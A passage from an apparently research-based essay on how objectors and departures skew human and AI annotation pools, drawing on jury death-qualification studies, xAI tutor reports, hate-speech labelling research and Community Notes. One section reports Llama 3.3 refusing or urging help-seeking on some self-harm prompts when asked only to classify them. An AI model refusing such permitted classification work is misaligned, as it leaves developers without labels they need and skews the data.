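Later work has mostly agreed with the earlier findings. In *Construing Motive in Videotaped Killings*, Goodman-Delahunty, Greene and Hsiao (1998) showed 198 mock jurors surveillance footage of a robber shooting a shop clerk. The film left no doubt about the killer's actions, so jurors only had to decide whether he had planned to kill. Supporters of the death penalty were more likely than opponents to infer criminal intent from his behaviour. The study measured support on a scale and did not use the courts' test, so it shows how the attitude affects jurors' reading of the evidence but gives no new estimate for the excluded group.

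Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also mention two studies, from 1968 and 1991, that found no greater tendency to convict. Cowan and colleagues had already rejected the 1968 study because it compared murder trials with robbery and burglary trials. The many other differences between those cases could have hidden any effect of the jurors.

The excluded group may have grown since 1985, when the Supreme Court allowed judges to dismiss anyone whose views would "substantially impair" their work as a juror, even if the person had not clearly refused to vote for death. The Death Penalty Information Center, a US non-profit, describes a survey in Orange County, California, in which 32% of people reporting for jury duty would automatically have voted for life imprisonment. If Jurow's 17.1-point gap applied to them, the skew would be 5.5 points. A larger group probably differs less from the remaining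 jurors, though, so the true skew may be lower.

More recent research has focused on race. In 11 jury selections in Wake County, North Carolina, death qualification removed 27% of Black prospective jurors and 12% of white ones, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Such evidence has not changed the law, and in December 2025 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a prisoner's challenge that relied on similar figures.

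### From jurors to annotators

For annotation, the most useful result is that people's objection to the death penalty also predicted how they saw a police witness, which is a separate matter. This fits Liu and colleagues' findings on moral convictions and factual beliefs. The mock trials measured this link in people whom a real selection rule would have removed.

A developer who assumes that all the missing objectors would have voted "not guilty" will overcorrect. In the filmed trial, more than half of the objectors voted guilty on the first ballot. That assumption would have led to an estimated skew of 13 points, when the observed votes imply about 4.

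Demographic variety among the remaining people is a poor substitute for the missing view. In Alameda County the rule excluded 21% of women and 13% of men, but adding women would probably do little to correct the skew. Sex had almost no correlation with first-ballot verdicts in the filmed trial (0.02), while attitude to the death penalty was the best predictor (0.19). The people who remain from a heavily excluded group may also be unusual members of it. In Solano County, California, Mona Lynch and Craig Haney found that the Black jurors who passed death qualification were unrepresentative of Black people in the original pool, which is another case of judgments missing not at random.

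Milder opponents cannot fully represent objectors either. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth found that 30% of people strongly opposed to the death penalty would still consider voting for it, so juries that exclude objectors still include some opponents. In Jurow's data, however, objectors differed on most attitude measures even from the people closest to them in opinion. An annotator pool that includes some critics of a practice may still lack the views of people who refuse any involvement with it.

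The comparison is weakest on why people are absent. Courts exclude objectors, including many who would be willing to serve, while annotators who object choose to leave. Every objector in the filmed-trial study had agreed to spend an afternoon judging a homicide. Someone who won't rate answers about assisted dying, even for pay, may hold more extreme views than a typical excluded juror, and might also refuse to join a study of people who refuse. The stakes also differ, because a juror who opposes executions has a reason to acquit that an annotator rating a chatbot's answer lacks. The Harris results suggest that this reason does not explain the whole gap among jurors, but it could explain some of it.

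Unlike jurors, annotators usually label alone, so objectors can't improve their colleagues' memory of the evidence. The finding about mixed juries therefore applies only where a team meets to settle disagreements. But a skew can matter more in annotation, because a pool of annotators may label thousands of items, and a tilt of 3 points that hardly matters in one verdict can recur in all of them.

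Haney found that questioning people about the death penalty before a trial can make them more inclined to think the defendant guilty, perhaps because it draws their attention to punishment before they have heard any evidence. Asking annotators at the outset whether they could accept assisted dying might similarly affect the labels of those who stay, so developers have reason to be careful when they ask about objections. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth asked their death-penalty questions in the middle of the interview, which let them check whether the answers before and after differed.

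## Chat-model feedback: finding where people leave

A chatbot's developer may have no record of the people missing from its feedback. By contrast, researchers can count the objectors dismissed from capital juries because judges dismiss them in open court. People can go missing from chatbot feedback at six points: they don't apply, they fail the screening, they turn down a project, they skip items, they quit, or the company removes them because their ratings disagree with its own or with other people's.

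Small losses at each point add up. Suppose objectors to assisted dying make up 20% of the people a developer could recruit, and at each of the six points the developer loses 20% of the remaining judgments from objectors and 10% of those from everyone else. Objectors would then supply only 11% of the final judgments. With the approval rates used earlier, 20% for objectors and 60% for everyone else, the developer would measure 55.6% approval instead of the true 52%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many people entered and left at every point and, if anyone asked them, why they left.

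The best-documented case is xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label its output. Business Insider (2025) and other outlets have reported parts of this case from internal documents and interviews with current and former staff. No study has measured whether tutors' departures changed Grok's answers.

### Applying: people who never join an AI project

Some people object to AI itself, including the work of building it, so they may never answer a job advertisement for annotators, whatever the topic of the data. Those who never apply don't appear in the developer's records, so an auditor has to compare the annotator pool with an outside survey. The auditor should ask for the advertisement, a list of the places where it appeared, and annotators' answers to at least one question about AI that a national poll has also asked.

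*Chain of Alignment* (2024), which used a public panel to help write rules for a language model, made this comparison. Its panel came from Prolific, a website that offers paid studies, and was matched to US adults by gender, age and political party. But 29% of the panel were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% of US adults in a 2023 Pew poll, and 19% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% in the Pew poll.

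A gap of that size could reverse a majority. Suppose a chatbot recommends an AI companion to a lonely widower, and 30% of people who are more concerned than excited approve, compared with 70% of everyone else. Then 62% of a panel with this make-up would approve, but only 49% of the public would. Matching the panel to the public by age and party would not have revealed the problem.

People's stated intentions show a similar pattern. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) compared people who thought they would probably join a survey panel combining humans and AI with people who thought they wouldn't. The willing group averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, and the unwilling group 3.13. The willing group also had a higher share of men and leaned further to the right (4.86 versus 4.26 on an 11-point scale), but the groups did not differ in education. Joining a survey panel is a smaller commitment than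 annotation work, so the gap among real job applicants could differ.

Some people with objections take the work anyway. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, in which 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 74% worried that AI helps spread disinformation. They may have stayed for the money, since 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it may have reached the most dissatisfied workers. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that everyone in a feedback pool accepts the technology.

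Attitudes to AI can affect labels even when a task has a correct answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the proposed value for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and planted errors, such as a figure from the wrong year. They randomly varied three things: whether the first three values were all correct or all incorrect, whether anyone who rejected a value had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which contained an error.

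At least a week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about AI and automation. This group was representative of US adults by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers invited everyone in it to do the task, but only 1,230 (39%) completed it, so they filled the remaining places with 1,554 people from Prolific who had not taken the survey.

Among the surveyed annotators, the more sceptical half let fewer wrong values through than the half who liked AI and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct values. The link between liking AI and missing errors remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The bonus and the quality of the first three values made no clear difference. The task was hard, with average accuracy of 68% when annotators had to supply corrections and 66% when they didn't. They caught only 31% of the errors that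 required them to understand the accounting rules.

The 1,554 people who had skipped the survey performed much like the surveyed people who liked AI. Beck and colleagues point out that these are the American annotators a developer would normally get. A pool that loses sceptics is less representative and may therefore also catch fewer machine errors. However, the experiment did not assign attitudes at random, so another trait that sceptics share could explain their accuracy. They had also all agreed to do a job involving AI, and people who refuse such jobs might perform differently.

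People answered the attitude questions before the invitation, so a developer who copied the design could audit for skew by comparing the answers of those who returned with the answers of those who did not. In this case, 1,957 people did not return.

### Screening: what developers test and what they publish

Developers can screen out objectors without asking about their beliefs, by testing whether applicants agree with the company on sensitive topics. An auditor should ask for the test, the answer key, the pass rate for each question and the answers of the people who failed. The test probably had little effect on the range of opinion if most of them failed on grammar, but it may have removed the objectors if they failed on two questions about assisted dying.

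*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the detail about annotators comes from three early papers.

| Paper | How the company selected annotators | What it published about them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Agreement with its researchers on flagging sensitive content and ranking answers | About 40 contractors, 53% of them in South-East Asia and 17% in the US; 75% under 35 |
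| Anthropic (2022) | Mainly the most prolific US crowdworkers, with no filter for agreement | All in the US, 68% white, about 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Tests of reading, writing, knowledge of the guidelines and agreement with its guidelines on sensitive topics | Neither their number nor their demographics |

Llama 2 is now of historical interest, but its test shows how screening can select for values. An applicant who understood Meta's guidelines on sensitive topics could still have failed for not sharing them. Meta described the test when discussing the people who wrote demonstrations, and did not say whether those who compared answers also had to pass it. Such a test is reasonable because a company needs people who will apply its guidelines, but testing whether applicants can follow the guidelines would serve that purpose without requiring them to agree.

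Anthropic did not filter for agreement, partly because it hoped to get more diverse data, and this was better for keeping dissenters. But choosing the most prolific workers could still have made objectors less likely to be selected, since someone who turns down contested tasks completes fewer tasks.

OpenAI's papers on GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, add nothing about how it hires or selects annotators. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 4 mention "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen don't cover the subject. An outside auditor therefore can't reconstruct the screening from published material and needs the company's cooperation.

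Academic papers report more, but they too omit most of what an auditor would need. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. On a hand-checked sample, the model matched the agreed answers about as often as human readers matched each other.

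| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Written guidelines made available | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Annotators' political orientation was not reported for any of the 72 tasks in the hand-checked sample. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting it for subjective topics, but also warn against collecting sensitive personal data unnecessarily. They searched for papers using annotation-related keywords, so reporting across the whole field may be worse.

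The 90.4% for recruitment is less reassuring than it looks, because a reader who learns that annotators came from Prolific still doesn't know how many people saw the job and turned it down.

### Accepting a project: faces and explicit material at xAI

People who pass the screening may leave when they learn what a project involves. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) told crowdworkers before they accepted the job that they would be reading hateful comments. Workers could pause or withdraw without penalty, and the pay of £9 an hour did not depend on speed. This is fair to the workers and makes dropout easier to study, because people who object can leave before they label anything. An auditor should ask for the notice, the number of people who saw it and the number who accepted.

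One xAI project called for tutors' own faces and voices. The Express Tribune's *xAI reportedly collected employee biometric data to develop Ani Grok chatbot* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes release forms that gave xAI broad rights to use employees' likenesses in its products. According to TechStory, the company did not make clear at first whether tutors had to take part, and a note a week later called such data "a job requirement". xAI denies forcing anyone, according to Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*. Business Insider reported that some workers refused to record their faces.

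These refusals seem to be mainly about privacy, so they don't necessarily reflect different views about chatbot answers. An auditor should find out whether xAI kept the refusers on other work, because if it did, their ratings stayed in the data. The recordings could still be skewed if willingness to appear on camera varied with age or sex.

Refusal to work with sexual material is harder to interpret. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI asked its human data team in the spring of 2025 to sign a waiver accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". In a later note, human resources told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

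Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with more than 30 current and former employees. Twelve had come across sexually explicit material, including requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Some who left cited psychological strain. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that one former worker quit because of the amount of upsetting material.

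These accounts describe distress, but they do not show that anyone left because they believed a chatbot should not produce sexual material for adults, though some of them may have believed it. Sexual material for adults also needs to be considered separately from child sexual abuse material. The former is contested, but the latter is illegal and almost nobody defends it, so a worker's revulsion at it is weak evidence of how they would rate a flirtatious chatbot.

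After the departures, xAI reportedly looked for people who had experience with adult content or were comfortable annotating it. This could skew the labels even if every departure was due to distress. People who are comfortable with explicit material probably judge it more leniently than the average user does, so the replacements would tend to approve sexual answers more often than the people they replaced. The hiring rule is defensible as a way to protect staff from harm, and on some tasks leniency would hardly matter. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* (2025) describes a project that involved transcribing explicit conversations, and people with different views should produce much the same transcript. The rule is much riskier when tutors decide which of two answers is better.

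### Skipping, quitting and removal

A skipped item may reflect the company's policy rather than the annotator's conscience. xAI originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. By the summer of 2025 the advice had changed, and someone working on the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-made nude images.

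An auditor should ask for a log of skipped items that records the topic, the person, any reason given and the rules in force that day. The auditor can then use statistical tests to look for patterns. A low skip rate alone is not enough, because a company can reduce it to zero by removing the option to skip. Objectors then have to quit or rate items they would rather avoid, and some may rate them carelessly.

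Annotators who choose their own topics can avoid a subject without skipping anything. Chalkidis reports that annotators for Anthropic's 2022 data and for Llama 2 wrote the opening message themselves and then compared the model's answers. Someone who rejects assisted dying could have worked for months without ever raising it. The pool would include objectors, but the ratings on assisted dying would come only from people willing to start a conversation about it. To detect this, an auditor needs the number of people who contributed to each contested topic, not just the number in the pool.

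People who quit have usually rated something first, so an auditor can learn more from them than from people who never applied. The auditor should ask for the date each person left, their project at the time, any reason they gave and their ratings. If leavers and their replacements rated some of the same items, the auditor can compare the two groups directly. Leavers' last ratings may not be typical, though, because someone close to quitting may be tired or upset. The auditor should count layoffs separately, because people who are laid off haven't refused anything. Tangermann reports that xAI laid off 500 workers in September 2025.

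Removing people for disagreeing can look like ordinary quality control. An auditor should ask whose judgment they disagreed with, on which items, and whether they also contradicted themselves. Someone who gives opposite answers to the same question a week apart is unreliable, but someone who always marks down answers that explain how to apply for an assisted death is consistent and may hold a view the developer needs to measure.

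The company's guidelines determine what counts as a mistake. In February 2025 Business Insider described a document that told xAI's tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and gave rated examples. In one, Grok was asked whether it is possible to be racist against white people, and it answered yes and added that the consequences may differ for marginalised groups. The document classed this as a violation of xAI's principles because the answer should have been "a hard yes", so a tutor who preferred the longer answer would have been wrong by the company's standard.

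One worker told Business Insider that the training process seemed designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs, and four workers felt that xAI's methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. The document is good evidence of what xAI wanted from its tutors, but the claim about filtering rests on one person's impression. Records of who passed the training and a confidential survey of their politics could be used to test it. Such filtering would fit Coyne's extension model but not the authority model.

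### When AI models do the rating

Developers increasingly have a language model do the rating. This removes most of the points where people leave, because a model doesn't apply for the job or quit. The people who choose the model and write its rules then decide whose judgment the labels represent.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a three-step system in which these decisions are easy to see.

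1. A language model, Llama 3.3, classifies each prompt, for example by topic and by whether it asks for a method, and notes whether each answer is a refusal.
2. Eight hand-written rules turn the classifications into a verdict on each answer, such as "helpful compliance" or "harmful compliance".
3. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which of two answers is better.

Suppose someone asks this system how to apply for an assisted death. If the model classifies the question as self-harm, the rules treat an informative answer as harmful compliance and rank a refusal above it. If the model classifies the question as benign, the rules rank the informative answer higher. The choice of category thus settles a moral dispute, and no annotator has the chance to object. However, the system stores every step, so a critic can point to the exact rule or classification they reject, which they couldn't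 do with a vote by anonymous annotators.

The results also depend on which model classifies the prompts. When Lyu and Rahmani repeated the classification with two other models, one reversed 46 of the 465 preference labels and left 10 pairs unlabeled, and the other reversed 40 and left 29 unlabeled.

An auditor should ask who wrote the rules, whom they consulted and who declined. Chalkidis concludes that the development teams most likely chose the objectives themselves, and for half of the model families he found no explicit statement of who decided. Public consultation would widen the group, but AI enthusiasts were overrepresented on the panel in *Chain of Alignment*, as they might be in an annotator pool.

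AI raters can also refuse. Lyu and Rahmani report that Llama 3.3 returned a usable classification for 192 of 200 test prompts (96%). In the other eight cases, it refused or encouraged the writer to seek help, although its task was only to classify the prompt. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so 36% of that group went unclassified. The model classified all 19 prompts that mentioned self-harm and were likely to attract needless refusals. Lyu and Rahmani do not establish why it refused, but safety training is a plausible cause. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot safety in African languages, also found that the safety-first design of many models can make them less suitable for judging other models' answers.

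Open refusals are easier to detect than default labels because they leave a record. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, human annotators marked 46 posts as hateful. The AI annotators missed an average of about 37 of these (80%), giving them a default label such as "No". A developer who checked only whether every post had a label would have found nothing wrong. The sample is small, but the category matters a great deal for moderation.

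AI models can err in opposite directions when they label offensive content. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models and found that Zephyr failed to flag about 73% of offensive posts, while Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and Qwen labelled 53%. The models differ in too many ways for the study to identify the cause. A developer can't apply one standard correction to AI labels, and has to check each model against human judgments on each contested topic.

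An auditor should ask for refusals and default labels by topic, and for the developer's policy on items the model did not label. Lyu and Rahmani neither retried their eight failures nor gave them default labels. Dropping unlabeled items removes some of the most sensitive material from the data. Human annotators could label them instead, but these are the items that objectors and distressed workers are most likely to skip.

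## Content moderation: who stays and what the classifier learns

Before a platform can remove hateful or violent posts automatically, people have to read a large number of them. A company or research team asks crowdworkers or moderators to label posts and uses the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts new posts into categories such as "hateful" and "acceptable". The platform might then set a threshold of 90%, removing any post that the classifier rates as at least that likely to be hateful and sending less certain cases to a human moderator, whose decision can become another label.

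Developers usually test a classifier on labelled posts held out of training. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, points out that this test can't detect an error shared by the training and test labels. If the same tolerant annotators labelled both sets, the classifier can score well while leaving up posts that most users would call hateful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users need to agree with a classifier's decisions, its training and test labels should represent those users. They retell the case of researchers who focused so much on agreement about television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

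### Too lenient or too strict

If the people most upset by hateful posts are the first to stop labelling and also the quickest to call a post hateful, the labels become too lenient when they leave. But moderation also attracts people who want such posts removed, and if they volunteer more readily than others, the labels become too strict.

Suppose 300 of a platform's 1,000 users are especially sensitive to slurs. They would call a certain post hateful 80% of the time, and the other 700 would do so 40% of the time, so the average across all users is 52%. If all 1,000 start labelling and half of the sensitive people quit, the average falls to 47%, and a majority vote changes the label from "hateful" to "acceptable". If sensitive people are instead twice as likely as others to volunteer, and nobody quits, the average is 58%. If they are twice as likely to volunteer and half of them then quit,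 it returns to 52%. The average can therefore be accurate even when people do not join and leave at random, and a change in pay or working conditions could then skew it.

A survey before the invitation, like the one in the greenhouse gas experiment, shows how people who join differ from people who don't. To learn who leaves, a developer can give every newcomer the same posts in the first session and later compare the first-session labels of people who quit with those of people who stayed. If the quitters called more posts hateful, their departure made the labels more lenient.

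Later sessions are less useful for this comparison because annotators' labels change as they work. Beck reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as a task went on. A pool of annotators can therefore become more lenient even if nobody leaves.

The prediction of leniency also assumes that the people a post hurts most judge it most harshly, but hurt and harshness may be only weakly linked. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected 31,980 ratings of 1,000 images and their prompts, and raters reported less harm to themselves than to others. Someone who thinks an image would harm other people, but is not upset by it, can judge it strictly and has little reason to quit.

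### Attitudes and labels

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether annotators' beliefs predict their labels. Its 641 American annotators, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, rated 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a dialect that people and classifiers often mistake for offensive language. The annotators then answered questions about their beliefs. The table shows how strongly each belief correlated with their average ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means that people who held the belief more strongly gave harsher ratings.

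| Annotator's belief or leaning | Anti-Black posts | Swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | No significant link |
| Offensive speech should be free from censorship | −0.39 | No significant link |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | No significant link |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |

If traditionalists stopped labelling, the labels would become more lenient on swearing but stricter on anti-Black posts, so the direction of the skew depends on the kind of post. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. The links between beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction. Conservative annotators also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

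Sap and colleagues asked people for their own opinions without defining offensive language. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of providing a definition in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, gave half of them a definition, and asked each person to rate 40 comments. The differences between world regions were smaller among people who had the definition but remained significant.

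Participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values. Those who scored one point above their country's average on care, the desire to protect others from physical and emotional harm, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive on a five-point scale. This is about a third of the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest average ratings. Those who scored one point higher on purity, a concern with bodily and spiritual contamination, rated comments 0.05 points more offensive.

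The direction of the skew can also depend on which group a post attacks. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that annotators outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than annotators in that group did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Losing annotators from the targeted group would therefore not always make the labels more lenient.

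None of these studies measured the attitudes of people who refused, so they are only indirect evidence about decliners.

### What attitudes add to age, sex and race

In the first study by Sap and colleagues, annotators' racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in their average offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts. Sex accounts for about 2% and race for about 1%, based on the reported differences between women and men and between Black and white annotators, converted to correlations. These percentages are squared correlations calculated separately for each trait, so they overlap. The study did not report results for age.

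Annotators' traits explain a much smaller share of the variation in individual ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analysed ten sets of labels and found that everything recorded about the annotators, including attitudes where available, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. The figure for the second study by Sap and colleagues was 4.5%. The same kind of information explained 72% of the variation in Americans' votes for president. Sap and colleagues' first study found stronger links partly because it averaged each person's ratings over five similar posts, which removes a lot of noise. Hu and Collier also modelled each trait as having the same effect on every post, so the opposite effects of traditional values on ratings of swearing and of anti-Black posts would partly cancel.

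*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four large datasets that record who gave each label. The statistical model included annotators' traits and hundreds of features of the text, and discarded effects that were small or uncertain. It also allowed for some annotators being harsher than others for reasons nobody recorded.

| Dataset | Annotators | Traits that predicted labels on their own |
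|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensive Reddit comments | 262 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech, social media comments | 1,385 | None |
| D3CODE, comments rated in 21 countries | 4,309 | The value placed on care |
| CTDP, comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan | 10,958 | Whether the annotator would remove the post or was fine with seeing it |

The D3CODE result is the best evidence that attitudes help predict labels beyond what demographics predict. The researchers split the annotators into two random halves, and care was the only trait that predicted labels on its own in both, even though the model also included age, sex and country. The CTDP result is less informative because wanting a post removed is almost the same judgment as calling it toxic, and because the analysis used only about 16% of the data.

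Age, sex and race can still matter in combination with other traits. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A developer who balanced the pool by age alone would miss this. In D3CODE, women seemed to give higher ratings than men to posts containing slurs related to prostitution.

Other studies have found stronger demographic effects. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced POPQUORN, found that Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than other groups did, and that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people. Maurer and colleagues suggest that these effects may have disappeared in their own analysis because they allowed for individual harshness. In a pool of 262 people, a few harsh raters can make a whole group look harsh. *Are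 we chasing ghosts?* (2026) traced some of the polarisation in toxicity labels to annotators' sex and ethnicity. This is compatible with Maurer and colleagues' findings if men and women disagree about particular posts but are equally harsh on average.

None of these studies gives a single figure for how much attitudes add to age, sex and race in predicting labels. They suggest that relevant beliefs predict labels better than demographics do, but both leave most of the variation between individual ratings unexplained. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation in their data to differences between individuals, compared with 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region.

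A developer who adjusted for every recorded trait could still miss much of the skew, because annotators can differ in ways those traits don't explain. As a rough calculation, suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1.3 points, and the recorded traits explain 10.6% of the variation, the highest figure in Hu and Collier's analysis. If the fifth of annotators predicted to be harshest from those traits left, the average rating would fall by about 0.15 points, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. If the fifth who are actually harshest left, and individual differences made up 39.5% of the variation, it would fall by about 0.3 points.

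Many teams could not even make this adjustment. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report no annotator demographics, and only three report political leanings. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used six annotators to label anti-immigrant TikTok comments. It did not screen the annotators by political orientation and lists this as a limitation.

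### Strict pools by design

Some teams choose strict annotators on purpose. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) gives the example of a project that sought people with direct experience of online harassment and, to exclude members of hateful communities, rejected anyone who did not label certain tweets as toxic. Sap and colleagues note that several other datasets relied on crowdworkers chosen for their liberal views. This is a legitimate choice under Coyne's extension model, in which annotators stand in for the designers. But the screening will make labels stricter than the public's unless enough sensitive people later leave to offset it.

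Some evidence suggests that Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier, matches some people's attitudes better than others'. Sap and colleagues found that its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from those who held fewer, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Davani and colleagues found that the tool agreed slightly more with people who placed a high value on care. The first result suggests that the tool is lenient and the second that it is strict, so it may be lenient on some posts and strict on others. Neither result shows whether annotators' departures contributed to these differences.

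### Volunteers who moderate

Volunteer moderators choose their communities and receive no pay, so they should be the clearest evidence of who wants to do this work. On Reddit, volunteers run each forum and can delete comments. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang, who, with two colleagues, studied more than a hundred forums and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Huang says the bias is not limited to one side, although Reddit users lean left on average.

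One experiment suggests that commitment to a cause is part of the explanation. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes how people with a political cause moderated comments. Those who saw the cause as part of their identity deleted 13% to 18% more opposing comments than supportive ones, compared with 0% to 9% for those who identified with it less. The moderators seemed to object to the comments' arguments rather than to rude wording.

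These volunteers are strict with opponents and lenient with allies, whereas the simple prediction is that they are strict with everyone. A classifier trained on removals from a forum whose moderators are all on one side could learn to treat the other side's opinions as a sign of abuse. Combining forums with opposing moderators might balance total removals between the two sides, but it would not make the individual labels any fairer.

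The largest public record of volunteer judgments comes from Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter) that adds context to misleading posts instead of removing them. Volunteers write the notes, and others rate whether they are helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 184 million ratings made by 1.3 million people between 2021 and 2025. About 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, so on average they each rated about 16 times as many notes as each of the other raters. The most active raters were also substantially more polarised than the rest, and they repeatedly rated notes about the same authors.

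The number of participants is a poor guide to whose judgment the ratings represent. In simulations, Nudo and colleagues removed some of the most active raters, reran X's own scoring program, and found that which notes reached the public often depended on a few dozen people.

According to Mohammadi et al. (2026), the pilot version of Community Notes showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, and contributors tended to favour notes by people on their own side. X then adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which estimates each rater's position from past ratings and shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This limits the power of one committed side, but a note on a divisive post may never win support from both. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) report this problem in a 13-country study, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral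 processes*. A system can therefore make lenient decisions even when its volunteers are strict. According to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X began to let AI accounts write notes in late 2025, but human volunteers still rate them.

A gap in how often volunteers flag each party does not prove bias either, because one party may post more misleading material. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. Two-thirds of the flagged posts came from Republicans. If hostile volunteers were the only cause, notes on Republican posts should have had more trouble winning support from both sides, but a politically diverse group of raters found 10% of them helpful, compared with 7% of notes on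 Democratic posts, Wolfson College, Oxford reports.

### Warnings, opt-outs and turnover in paid work

Paid annotators are less free to act on their convictions. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a crowdworker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent. Some annotators depend on this income and feel they can't switch projects, since the disturbing one may pay best. Financial need can therefore keep sensitive people in the annotator pool, which would limit the drift towards leniency.

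Some employers let people leave the task without losing their income. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), contractors rated toxic text through Google's internal labelling platform. They were paid for their time, not for each item, and could split their hours between this task and others without toxic content or opt out altogether, as some did. This policy protects workers but also makes it easier for the most sensitive to leave, so a developer who offers it has more reason to check how the labels change.

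A warning before the task begins has a similar effect, but people who decline then leave no labels for comparison. The Stanford group also suggests blurring graphic images so that workers can recognise harmful content without seeing all of it. Blurring could keep more of the sensitive workers in the pool, but it might also make the images seem milder and lead to more lenient labels.

Annotators can also avoid single posts. *D3CODE* (2024) offered the option "I don't understand this message", and women and people over 50 were generally more likely to choose it, so their labels were more often missing. If older people also rate posts more harshly, as those over 60 did in POPQUORN, their missing labels would make the average slightly more lenient. Confusion is a more likely reason for choosing this option than moral objection, but both could affect the data in the same way.

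Annotators may also grow numb to the material before they quit. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame before a second job posing as a sex chatbot. Over several months he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, and became so numb that the sight of a naked person no longer affected him, and he eventually quit. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is, and he was describing scenes, not judging whether they were acceptable. As with the explicit material at xAI, distress is also not evidence of a moral objection. But such numbness is one more reason not to rely on the last labels from someone who quits.

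No study appears to have compared the labels of paid moderators who left with those of moderators who stayed, so the claim that departures make labels too lenient is plausible but untested. The evidence of strictness is better for volunteer moderators, but most of it concerns how they treat political opponents.

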